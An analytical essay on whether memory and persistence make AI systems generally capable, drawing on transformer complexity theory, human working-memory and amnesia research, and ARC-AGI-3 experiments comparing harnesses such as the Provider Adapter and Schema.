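Merrill and Sabharwal proved their positive results for an idealised transformer. Its attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions, averages evenly over only the best-matching positions. Each position can attend only to earlier positions, not to itself, and the normalisation step is slightly more flexible than usual. Real models use a smoother form of attention, but Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that such models can also simulate any Turing machine if their chains are unlimited. No one has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, so the gap between the first and fourth rows rests on a conjecture.

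Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove without any such conjecture that transformers can solve more problems with longer chains of thought. For any reasonable number of steps *r*(*n*) that is at least *n*, and any ε above zero, transformers can solve some problems in *r*(*n*)^(1+ε) steps that no transformer can solve in a number of steps proportional to *r*(*n*). So for any polynomial limit on the number of steps, some larger polynomial limit lets transformers solve more problems.

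*Ceiling of a Task* tested the theory on a version of the cups problem limited to the 60 orders that an even number of swaps can produce. Small transformers that wrote down the running result reached 100% accuracy on sequences of up to 128 moves. When the researchers erased the written steps, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing. Models trained to answer without writing any steps could track about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

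The size of the context window also limits which problems a transformer can solve. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that transformers of fixed size with a window of *s*(*n*) tokens, where *s*(*n*) is at least *n*, can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to *s*(*n*). In its construction, the transformer writes about *s*(*n*) tokens for each step of the Turing machine it simulates. Li and Wang's *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) reduces this to *s*(*n*)*ᶜ*, where a larger transformer can make *c* as small as desired. For a memory of a million symbols and *c* = 0.1, the number of tokens per step falls from about a million to about four, ignoring constant factors.

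*Position: The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management* (2026) objects that lengthening the context window for each longer input gives a family of machines instead of one universal machine. A deployed model has a fixed window, so any claim of universality has to be about the model together with the harness that manages its context. Even then the claim is an idealisation, because every real disk has limited space and a real computer is universal only in the sense that its owner could keep adding storage.

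### A universal machine still needs a program

A home computer from 1982 is universal too, if someone keeps supplying it with floppy disks. Given the weights of GPT-6 Astra and the software to run them, it could run Astra, though extremely slowly. But nobody would call the computer generally capable before it had that program, and it can't find one itself. A machine is universal if, for every computable task, there is some program that would make it do the task. To be generally capable, a system must already have suitable programs or be able to find them in a reasonable time.

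Suppose an organiser has to decide which of 100 people to invite to an event, subject to many conditions such as "invite Ann or Bob, or leave out Carla". A program a few lines long can try every possible guest list, and it will certainly find an acceptable one if there is one. It keeps running without losing its place, and it needs hardly any memory, since the list it is checking takes up only 100 bits. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ lists, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion lists a second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A computer a million times faster would still need 40 million years.

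The organiser needs a better method, and adding memory doesn't provide one. Computer scientists call this kind of puzzle 3-SAT when each condition involves at most three variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, even with the best possible method.

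In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately disproved the hypothesis. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that both companies published their proofs with files in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof step by step. OpenAI's algorithm takes less than exponential time and only a polynomial amount of memory, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that Paturi was surprised, although the computer scientist Ryan Williams had long doubted the hypothesis. Any universal computer could have run the algorithm in 1999, but nobody knew the algorithm until 2026.

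The organiser can't use it yet either. Both companies' algorithms are purely theoretical, and as Tamindir points out, Anthropic's paper doesn't claim to solve such puzzles in practice. Whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm is a form of the P versus NP problem, which is still open.

For some problems, no fast program of a given kind exists. The determinant and the permanent are sums calculated from a square table of numbers, differing only in the signs of their terms. There are fast methods for calculating the determinant. But NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that a Claude model has proved that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a polynomial number of steps, and that the proof passed Lean's checks.

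Training a model is also a search for a program, and the search can miss a program that exists. A shallow circuit can solve one of the problems in *Ceiling of a Task*, a relative of the cups problem. But transformers trained to answer it in one pass got only a quarter of the 128-move sequences right, because training did not find the circuit. In a test of the 60-order problem in words, Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, scored 62% on four moves and 29% on eight, even with its full chain of thought. Newer models would probably do much better, but Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems are about what some setting of the weights can do and don't guarantee that training will find it.

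### Minds that can explain anything

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to create any explanation that any mind could. If he is right, an AI system that was also a universal explainer could differ from people only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with paper and computers.

Deutsch thinks a universal computer is a universal explainer only if it has a particular kind of program, one that creates new conjectures and criticises them. He held that nobody knew how to write such a program. His argument applies only to systems that already have it, so it can't show that a system with memory is generally capable.

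Deutsch's claim that such minds differ only in speed and memory is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose two minds with identical hardware work on the guest list. One tries every list, which takes 40 trillion years. The other notices that the guests fall into ten groups of ten, with no conditions between groups, so it has to try at most 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 combinations, which takes about ten microseconds. Both would eventually finish, so on Deutsch's account they differ only in speed. But the difference comes from the method, and no realistic amount of extra memory or faster hardware would let the first mind catch up.

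Systems can differ just as much in how much data they need to learn. One may learn a rule from ten examples, while another needs ten million and may never get that many. This is why ARC Prize includes efficiency in its definition of AGI.

A defender of Deutsch could answer that the slower mind, being a universal explainer, can learn the better method too. That is a good reason to doubt that there are ideas people will never understand. But the slower mind would have to discover the method or learn it from someone else, and Deutsch's argument sets no limit on how long that might take.

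## Memory and intelligence in people and animals

People who expect memory to make an AI system intelligent are probably thinking of other people rather than of Turing machines. People who remember what they read and can follow a long argument are usually clever, and those who lose their memory in old age may no longer be able to look after themselves. It therefore seems that a machine would become more intelligent if it gained memory.

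Psychologists who study the link between memory and intelligence have mostly measured working memory, the ability to keep a few things in mind while using them, such as the carried digits in a long sum. Its nearest counterpart in an AI system is the context window. Notes that a system keeps for months are more like human long-term memory, and the best evidence on how that relates to intelligence comes from people who have lost it.

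### How closely working memory and reasoning go together

Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal put the strongest version of the idea in the title of their 1990 paper, *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?!* They ran four studies with between 412 and 723 participants each. In one of the memory tasks, a computer briefly showed American Air Force recruits three letters, such as H, N and C, and then the instruction "Add 4" (Kaufman, 2014, *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning*). The correct answer was L, R and G, each four places later in the alphabet.

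The recruits who did well on such tasks also tended to do well on reasoning tests, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.90. (A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no such relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for.)

Later estimates vary widely. Randall Engle and colleagues found a weaker link in 1999. In 2005 Phillip Ackerman, Margaret Beier and Mary Boyle averaged the results of 86 samples and found an even weaker one. Groups led by Michael Kane and Klaus Oberauer replied that this average was too low. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) collects these figures, and the table adds their squares.

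| Analysis | What it compared | Correlation | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyllonen and Christal, 1990 | Latent factors for working memory and reasoning, four samples | 0.80 to 0.90 | 64% to 81% |
| Engle and colleagues, 1999 | Latent factors for working memory and fluid intelligence | 0.59 | 35% |
| Ackerman, Beier and Boyle, 2005 | Working memory and intelligence, average of 86 samples | 0.48 | 23% |
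| Kane's group, 2005 | Latent factors for working memory and fluid intelligence, 14 data sets | 0.72 | 52% |
| Oberauer's group, 2005 | Latent factors, from a reanalysis of Ackerman's data | 0.85 | 72% |

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge. A latent factor is a statistical estimate of what several tests have in common, so the peculiarities of any one test have little effect on it. That is one reason the figures in the replies were higher. Beier and Ackerman answered both groups in *Working Memory and Intelligence: Different Constructs* and, as the title suggests, still held that the two are distinct.

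The highest estimates of how closely working memory and reasoning are related are probably too high. Kyllonen and Christal measured reasoning partly with arithmetic word problems and working memory partly with sums such as 8/4, so anyone good at arithmetic had an advantage on both. An unmotivated participant would have done badly on both. Hagemann and colleagues conclude that the two abilities share about 50% to 60% of their variation when researchers use latent factors. That is a large overlap for two psychological measures, but much less than if they were the same ability.

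People's reasoning ability seems to be related less to how much they can store in working memory than to how well they can control their attention while remembering. *Working Memory and Fluid Intelligence*, by Conway, Getz and colleagues, describes an experiment that compared two tests. In the first, people heard a list of words and repeated it. In the second, they read sentences aloud and then recalled the last word of each, so they had to remember words while doing something else. Scores on a verbal college-entrance test had a correlation of 0.35 with the first test and 0.59 with the second. Some patients with brain damage could repeat only two digits in a row but functioned rather normally on a wide range of complex tasks. A bigger context window or a folder of notes gives an AI system more storage, but controlling attention still depends on the model.

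### Whether training memory raises intelligence

In Medical Xpress' *'Brain training' may boost working memory, but not intelligence* (2013), Engle compares the correlation between working memory and intelligence with the one between height and weight. Tall people tend to be heavier, but gaining weight doesn't make anyone taller. To find out whether working memory causes intelligence, researchers have to change working memory and see whether intelligence changes too.

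In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008), Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues had volunteers practise a task called the dual n-back for about 25 minutes a day. In the usual version, a square jumps around a grid while a voice reads out letters, and the player has to notice when the position or the letter matches the one *n* steps earlier. As the player improves, *n* increases. After 8 to 19 days, the volunteers did better than untrained people on tests of fluid intelligence, and those who had trained for longer gained more. Training accounted for 7% of the variation in those scores.

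The comparison group had done nothing in the meantime, so the trained volunteers may have expected to improve and tried harder. Thomas Redick and colleagues tested this in 2013 by giving one comparison group the same amount of practice at searching for objects on a screen. After 20 sessions, the memory group was much better at the n-back but had gained no more fluid intelligence than the others, and its scores had fallen on six of eight tests. Another replication, *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, found that gains on the trained task lasted at least six months but did not carry over to anything else the researchers measured.

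Monica Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Charles Hulme pooled 87 publications in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (2016). Such analyses express each gain in standard deviations, and one standard deviation is 15 points on an IQ scale. Hagemann and colleagues summarise the results for training compared with another activity:

- about 0.8 on the trained tasks or very similar ones
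- about 0.3 on other tests of working memory, which psychologists call near transfer
- less than 0.1 on verbal and nonverbal ability, reading and arithmetic, which they call far transfer

A far-transfer effect of 0.1 standard deviations would equal 1.5 IQ points. Schwaighofer, Fischer and Bühner (2015) found slightly larger effects, 0.14 for nonverbal and 0.16 for verbal ability, but these gains had disappeared by the follow-up tests. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined several meta-analyses and estimated far transfer at zero after correcting for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

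These results are weaker evidence against a causal link than they appear, because the training barely increased working memory in adults. Sala and colleagues estimate near transfer in adults at only 0.15 standard deviations when the comparison group also did something demanding. If each standard deviation of extra working memory raised intelligence by 0.72 standard deviations, matching the correlation that Kane's group found, the expected gain would be 0.15 × 0.72 ≈ 0.11 standard deviations, or less than two IQ points. Sala and colleagues calculate that detecting even an effect of 0.3 standard deviations requires around 175 people per group, but the typical study has about 20.

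Typically developing children are a better test. Their near transfer was 0.43, so the same reasoning predicts a gain of about 0.31, or between four and five IQ points. But Sala and colleagues found no far transfer in any age group. If improvements in working memory caused improvements in other abilities, studies with larger improvements in the first should also have had larger improvements in the second. Melby-Lervåg and her co-authors found that they did not.

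Some evidence suggests that training working memory can improve reasoning. Schmiedek, Lövdén and Lindenberger (2014) had 101 young adults practise twelve tests in more than 100 one-hour sessions. Their reasoning improved, and some of the gain remained two years later. But the tests also covered perceptual speed and memory for events, so the gain can't be attributed to working memory training alone. *Training Working Memory for Two Years* (Watrin, Hülür and Wilhelm, 2022) found no evidence that an even longer programme improved intelligence. The most encouraging result comes from a randomised trial in German primary schools, in which six- and seven-year-olds trained their working memory during ordinary lessons. They improved in geometry and fluid intelligence, and three years later they were 16 percentage points more likely than other children to enter an advanced secondary school.

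According to the British Psychological Society's *Working memory training won't make you more intelligent*, education is the only kind of training that consistently raises intelligence. It takes several hours a day for many years and teaches much besides memory.

Hagemann and colleagues did the opposite and reduced people's working memory. Sixty volunteers solved pattern puzzles from a standard intelligence test while doing one of four second tasks. The tasks that loaded the central executive, the part of working memory that directs attention, lowered the puzzle scores. They accounted for 15% of the variation in those scores, compared with 40% of the variation in tests of working memory. If reasoning were little more than working memory, the two figures should have been about equal. Reasoning evidently needs working memory, but it also needs other things that extra working memory doesn't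 supply.

### Losing memory and keeping intelligence

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain. Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death, was 27 and had severe epilepsy. The operation reduced his seizures but left him almost unable to form new memories of events. When the psychologist Brenda Milner examined him in 1955, he gave the date as March 1953. Yet his IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation.

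H.M.'s profile was a milder version of GPT-5's, with strength in some abilities but almost no capacity to store new long-term memories. He could still use what he had learned in his first 27 years and hold a conversation as long as nothing distracted him. He could also acquire some skills. Over three days he learned to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, although each day he did not remember having practised before.

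In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three people whose cases make it less likely that H.M. had needed his hippocampus to become intelligent in the first place. One had suffered damage to the hippocampus at birth, one by the age of four and one at nine. None could give a reliable account of the day's events. All three attended ordinary schools, learned to speak, read and write, and acquired factual knowledge at low average to average levels. However, each kept part of the hippocampus and most of the neighbouring tissue, which may have contributed to this learning.

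An exceptional memory doesn't bring exceptional intelligence either. In 2006, Elizabeth Parker, Larry Cahill and James McGaugh described Jill Price, who could say what she had done on almost any date since 1980. She had been an ordinary student and found it hard to learn things by heart. Researchers later found more people with extraordinary memories of their own lives, whose other abilities are mostly unremarkable. They do about as well as anyone else on most standard memory tests, and in a 2013 experiment by Lawrence Patihis and colleagues they were just as likely to "remember" words that had not been on a list.

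IQ tests make amnesia look less serious than it is. Each question includes everything needed to answer it, and the test takes only an hour or two, so H.M. never had to remember what the examiner had asked him the day before. A job does require memory from one day to the next. In the 1960s H.M. worked at a rehabilitation centre, mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays. After six months he could do the task but could not describe the work or the place. He lived with relatives and later in a nursing home, and the three young patients could not safely be left alone either. (The essayist Gwern Branwen goes further, claiming that amnesiacs make no discoveries.) An AI system that scores well on separate questions could have the same weakness.

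### The case for an artificial hippocampus

Sangjun Park, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, makes a much stronger claim in *Position: Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI* (2026), that explicit memory is the foundation of artificial general intelligence. Park distinguishes explicit memory, which includes events and facts, from implicit memory, which includes habits and skills. Explicit memory can form after one experience, while implicit memory builds up through repetition, as each error slightly adjusts the connections in the brain.

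Training changes a language model's weights a little at a time to reduce errors, and spreads what the model learns across a great many weights. Park therefore classes everything a model knows as implicit memory, and compares a model's written multiplication to someone working an abacus without understanding numbers. Park argues that planning, logical reasoning and awareness of what one knows all depend on explicit memory in people, and that a model therefore needs explicit memory too to reach human level.

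The proposed module would store an experience immediately and recover all of it from a fragment, much as the word "summer" can bring back a beach and the sound of waves. Each experience arrives as a list of numbers, which the module converts into an index *S* whose entries are nearly all zero. A table *A* records which entries have been active together, and a second table *P* links each entry to the content it stands for. Recall from a partial index then takes two steps:

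*S*′ = σ(*A* *S*ₚₐᵣₜᵢₐₗ)

*Y* = *Pᵀ* *S*′

In the first step, *A* fills in the missing entries and σ keeps only the strongest entries. In the second, *P* turns the completed index back into the stored experience, *Y*. Every new experience strengthens the links in *A* between entries that are active together, even when there is no error to correct.

Park responds to the objection that language models already do very well without such a module by arguing that implicit learning can take a machine much further than it takes a person. The models are trained on more text than a person could read in a lifetime, and their training computes a separate correction for every weight, which no brain could do.

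The patients' cases support part of this position. Park expects a system without memory for events to fail at a year-long project, and H.M.'s working life is a good example of that failure. But the claim that logical reasoning depends on the hippocampus is hard to reconcile with these cases. H.M. still reasoned normally after losing most of his hippocampus. Park in effect anticipates this objection by arguing that reasoning draws on factual knowledge, which H.M. had acquired before his operation. But Vargha-Khadem's patients acquired much of their factual knowledge after the damage. Park cites them as people with intact factual memory, but only to argue that fluent language doesn't need explicit memory. If factual knowledge can grow despite a badly damaged hippocampus, reasoning that depends on that knowledge may not need a healthy hippocampus either.

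A language model's position is closer to H.M.'s, since it acquires most of its knowledge before anyone uses it. Researchers dispute whether that knowledge is explicit. Jia and colleagues, whose survey appeared in the first section, compare the weights to the neocortex, which stores people's general knowledge. Park compares them to the basal ganglia, which run habits, and considers it nearly impossible to solve high-level logical problems by habit alone. The disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that models at OpenAI and Anthropic produced in October 2026 are hard to reconcile with Park's view. Unless those models contain an undisclosed memory module, either habit can do far more than Park thinks or the weights already hold something like factual knowledge.

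Park suggests a cleaner test, in which developers would train a model without any multiplication problems, then teach it addition and the definition of multiplication. If it could then multiply large numbers, that would be strong evidence of explicit memory. Success on ordinary problems doesn't count, because the developers may have trained the model on similar ones. That precaution is reasonable, but it also excludes most of the evidence that could refute the theory.

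Even if Park is right, explicit memory would be necessary but not sufficient for human-level AI. Park writes that the memory module would work well only if the model's own reasoning were explicit, and leaves open whether it is.

### From people to other minds

Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University, outperformed university students on a test of memory for numerals. In the experiment, which Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa published in 2007, five numerals appeared on a screen and then turned into white squares, which the participant had to touch in numerical order. When the numerals were visible for only about a fifth of a second, Ayumu got roughly 80% of the trials right and the students got about 40%.

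The students had practiced much less than Ayumu. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained two people on the task and reported in 2009 that they did as well as Ayumu. The original experiment therefore doesn't show that chimpanzees have better memories than people. But even a tie counts against inferring general intelligence from a memory score, because the students could also do algebra and write essays.

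The correlations in people come from comparing individuals who share one basic brain design. Good health, schooling and favourable genes can improve many abilities at once, so a person with a good working memory probably has other strengths too. Machines may lack these common causes. Expensive phones, for example, tend to have both more storage and better cameras because manufacturers put both into their best models, but adding a large memory card to a cheap phone doesn't improve its camera. Developers can likewise give a weak model persistent memory by adding a notes file.

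The disappointing results of the training studies in people are poor evidence that more memory would do little for a machine. Weeks of practice raise an adult's working memory by a fraction of a standard deviation, whereas a developer can make a model's context window a hundred times larger.

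## Experiments that change the memory and keep the model

AI researchers can run the same model in two harnesses that carry forward different information. The weights stay the same, so any difference in the results comes from the harness or from chance. This comes close to changing memory while leaving everything else as it was, which psychologists can't do with people. The clearest evidence of this kind comes from ARC-AGI-3, the test made of unfamiliar puzzle games that ARC Prize released in March 2026.

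### Working out a game from nothing

The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In a game called cd82, one key rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint, and the player has to reproduce a small picture shown in the corner of the screen.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report on the test, describes how the foundation built and scored the games. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

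The score for a level depends on how many actions the player takes:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

Here *a* is the system's number of actions and *h* is roughly the median number among people who completed the level. If people need 20 actions and a system needs 40, it scores 25%. If it needs 200, it scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer doesn't lower the score. A system can score at most 115% on a level, so a lucky shortcut can't make up for many bad levels.

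Each level is weighted by its number, so level 6 counts six times as much as level 1. A system that matched people on the first five levels of a six-level game and failed the last would score 15/21, or about 71%.

A score of 100% means playing every level as efficiently as the median person who finished it, which most people don't manage. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

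There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. Scores on different sets are not directly comparable.

### What the two harnesses keep

In the standard harness, the model replies to each screen with text that ends in an action. The harness carries that text forward, but not the model's private reasoning. If a model playing cd82 works out privately that the third key rotates the bucket, it has to write this in its reply to keep it. If the reply contains only the name of the key, the model has to discover what the key does again on the next move.

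GPT-6 Astra kept very compact notes. In one game it recorded a three-step plan for two mechanisms as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", according to ARC Prize.

The standard harness had another weakness when OpenAI examined it in July 2026. It deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A single grid takes 4,096 characters, so at most 42 grids would fit, but one of Astra's games ran to more than 700 frames.

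The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that a company designed for its own models. For Astra, these are retained reasoning, which gives it back its earlier private reasoning, and compaction, which gives it a summary of the older moves in long games.

According to ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, neither harness lets the model run code or search the web by default. In one harness the model has to choose what to write down, while the other gives it back most of its earlier thinking automatically. The comparison therefore has no condition without memory. It also doesn't test memory that outlasts a task, because both harnesses keep information only within a game.

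### Astra with each kind of memory

ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
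| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

At maximum effort, the better memory raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. When the model solved a game with both harnesses at the same effort, the runs with the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. The model no longer had to work out the same things on every move.

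The best run, at high effort, scored 99.9%. But ARC Prize publishes single runs rather than averages, so differences of a few points among the adapter scores may be due to chance.

Astra scored far better at maximum effort than at low effort in the standard harness, but effort made almost no difference in the Provider Adapter. This is probably because a model that loses its conclusions has to work out each rule again every time, which more thinking helps it do, while a model that keeps them has to work out each rule only once.

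In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with reasoning effort set to "none" as with effort set to "low". ARC Prize doesn't explain this surprising result. It could be partly chance, but the harness may also have contributed, because it keeps visible replies and discards private reasoning. With private reasoning switched off, Astra may have reasoned in its visible reply, while at low effort it may have reasoned briefly in private and lost that reasoning.

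The 96.7% score in the Provider Adapter suggests that retained private reasoning is not the main source of the improvement, at least at this setting, because there should have been no private reasoning to retain. Compaction is a more likely explanation if the standard harness was still deleting old messages in September, but ARC Prize didn't test the two features separately. The score doesn't show that the games require no reasoning, since Astra could presumably still reason step by step in its replies.

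Nothing in the Provider Adapter told Astra how to play. The skills of exploring a game, guessing its rules and planning a route must already have been in the weights when Astra scored 62.7%, and the better memory let the model use them for longer. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected even an AI that solved the games to need many more moves. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. Forgetting a rule can keep such a model from solving a game that it would otherwise solve efficiently.

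### The same settings in a weaker model

If memory were the only thing missing, other recent models should improve as much as Astra did. OpenAI ran a similar experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games in July 2026. Sol's score rose from 13.3% in the official harness to 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level in the official harness.

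The result also changed the interpretation of earlier failures. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had examined 160 recorded games by two models that scored below 1%. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the bucket, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never combined these facts into a plan to copy the picture. ARC Prize concluded that the models could observe an effect but couldn't fit it into an overall understanding of the game.

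OpenAI saw similar confusion in Sol and found that much of it came from the harness, which made Sol lose its plan after every move and so appear unable to plan. After OpenAI fixed the problem, Sol still scored only 38.3%, so most of the shortfall remained. Attributing Opus 4.7's failure to discarded reasoning would require a similar test of that model.

Sol's 38.3% and Astra's 98.6% come from different sets of games, and ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about which set is harder. The technical report describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while the testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The choice of games is unlikely to explain a 60-point difference between two models with such similar memory.

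When Astra came out, journalists made a less fair comparison, setting its 99.9% against Sol's 7.8% even though only Astra had the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage did this. With the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, so the better model added about 55 points. Giving Astra the better memory added another 37.

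The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* makes another doubtful comparison, placing Sol's 38.3% ahead of Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. Sol's score came from the public games with OpenAI's preferred settings, while Opus 5's was an official score. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that there was time to test Opus 5 only at high effort.

Among newer models, GPT-6.2 scores 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7% in ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that runs to 20 November 2026. The list doesn't include the harness used for each score, but these appear to be the models' best runs. Two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz from November 2026 give lower scores for the standard harness. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports 79% for Fable 5.2.

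The better memory seems to add about 30 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score and 19 to Fable 5.2's, compared with 36 for the first Astra. The smaller gains may mean that models are getting better at deciding what to write down. But the gain also has to shrink as the standard score approaches 100%, because the score with the better memory can't exceed 100%.

Smaller models remain far behind. ARC Prize lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.4% and the still smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%. Haiku may have had the less helpful harness, so the scores may not be directly comparable. If both models had the same memory features, the difference in scores must come from the weights.

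### When the harness contains the strategy

A harness can also raise the score by supplying something other than memory. The ARC Prize Foundation showed this with a program that replays moves people had recorded. The program scores 100% on every public game but would not help on a new one.

Less extreme harnesses can have the same fault. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the others. With a harness from a team at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation took this as evidence that a harness developed on known games doesn't reliably help with unknown ones.

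According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet objects to harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that a company developed for other purposes and offers to all its customers, as long as the tester reports them along with the cost. Retained reasoning and compaction are settings of this kind, since OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and Codex.

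*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness that is harder to classify because it gives the model a method of investigation as well as a memory. The model writes what it has learned about a game as a program that predicts the result of each action. The harness checks the program against every move so far, uses it to search for a route to the goal, and stops the model's plan as soon as a prediction fails. None of this refers to a particular game.

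Together with OpenAI's test, Schema makes it possible to follow one model through four harnesses on the same 25 public games.

| Harness | What it gives the model | GPT-5.6 Sol's score |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness, July 2026 | Its own replies and recent screens | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's settings | Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Codex | Lasting notes, and tools for running code | 62.3% |
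| Schema | A program it can test and search | 96.7% |

OpenAI ran the first two tests and Zeng and colleagues ran the others, so the conditions may not match exactly. Still, less than a third of the total improvement came from retained reasoning and compaction. Most of the improvement came after Sol could also run code, and much of that gain appeared only when Sol had a procedure for checking its ideas. The other models in Zeng and colleagues' study showed the same pattern. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Anthropic's coding harness and 99.2% in Schema, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45.4% and 86.1%.

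Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the form of the memory matters. In the ten games that required the most actions from people, they replaced Schema's program with prose notes, and Opus 4.8's score fell from 72.9% to 58.8%. In one level, the model with prose notes kept reconsidering how the pieces fitted together and took 1,219 actions, while the model with a program took 279.

Much of the program's advantage over prose may come from what the model can do with it. A computer can run a program and search it for a plan, which it can't do with a paragraph. When the researchers kept the program and removed only the planning tool, the score fell to 59.2%, almost as low as with prose. The program's higher score therefore doesn't establish that programs are easier to remember than prose.

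Storing knowledge as a program seems to help it last. In MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms, GPT-6 Astra used Schema and learned that a player on ice slides until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, after at least 20 compactions, it used the rule to plan a 38-move route through a new ice maze, and every move went as predicted. At about 20,000 actions, the program was about 2,000 lines long, while the version that used prose had more than 6,000 lines of notes.

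### Loops with little behind them

An earlier attempt to give a model memory and persistence had disappointed people. In March 2023 the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a program that ran GPT-4 in a loop. The user entered a goal, and the model split it into smaller tasks and chose a command. AutoGPT carried out the command, saved the result and called the model again. It could search the web, write files and look up what it had stored earlier. Within weeks it became one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

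AutoGPT had simple versions of persistent memory and sustained reasoning, and it was not generally capable. Users reported that it often repeated steps, strayed from the goal, or spent their money without finishing anything, though these reports are anecdotal. AutoGPT's memory was also crude, so we can't tell from its failures how much the model was responsible.

The makers of Prime Agent, a harness, report that it scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Claude Opus 5. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, adapted it for ARC Prize's competition, which requires an open model running offline on a single graphics processor. The adapted system never scored above 0.27% on the hidden games. It restarted levels more than 350 times across ten games without reaching a goal.

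Banwait raised the score to 16.53% with a new system whose main addition was a component that describes each screen to the model. It lists the objects and their arrangement, and suggests what each object might do and how to check. Banwait concludes that these models fail mainly because they can't recognize the layout in a grid of numbers, not because they can't plan. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks the format does not hold back the leading models, and Astra's scores support this. Both may be right, because they are discussing models of very different strength. The competition's games and nine-hour limit also made Banwait's task harder, so the model doesn't account for the whole difference from 95.5%.

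A system can even reason in a loop and have hardly any other ability. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a network by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau with only 7 million weights. The model solves the older ARC puzzles. In these, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

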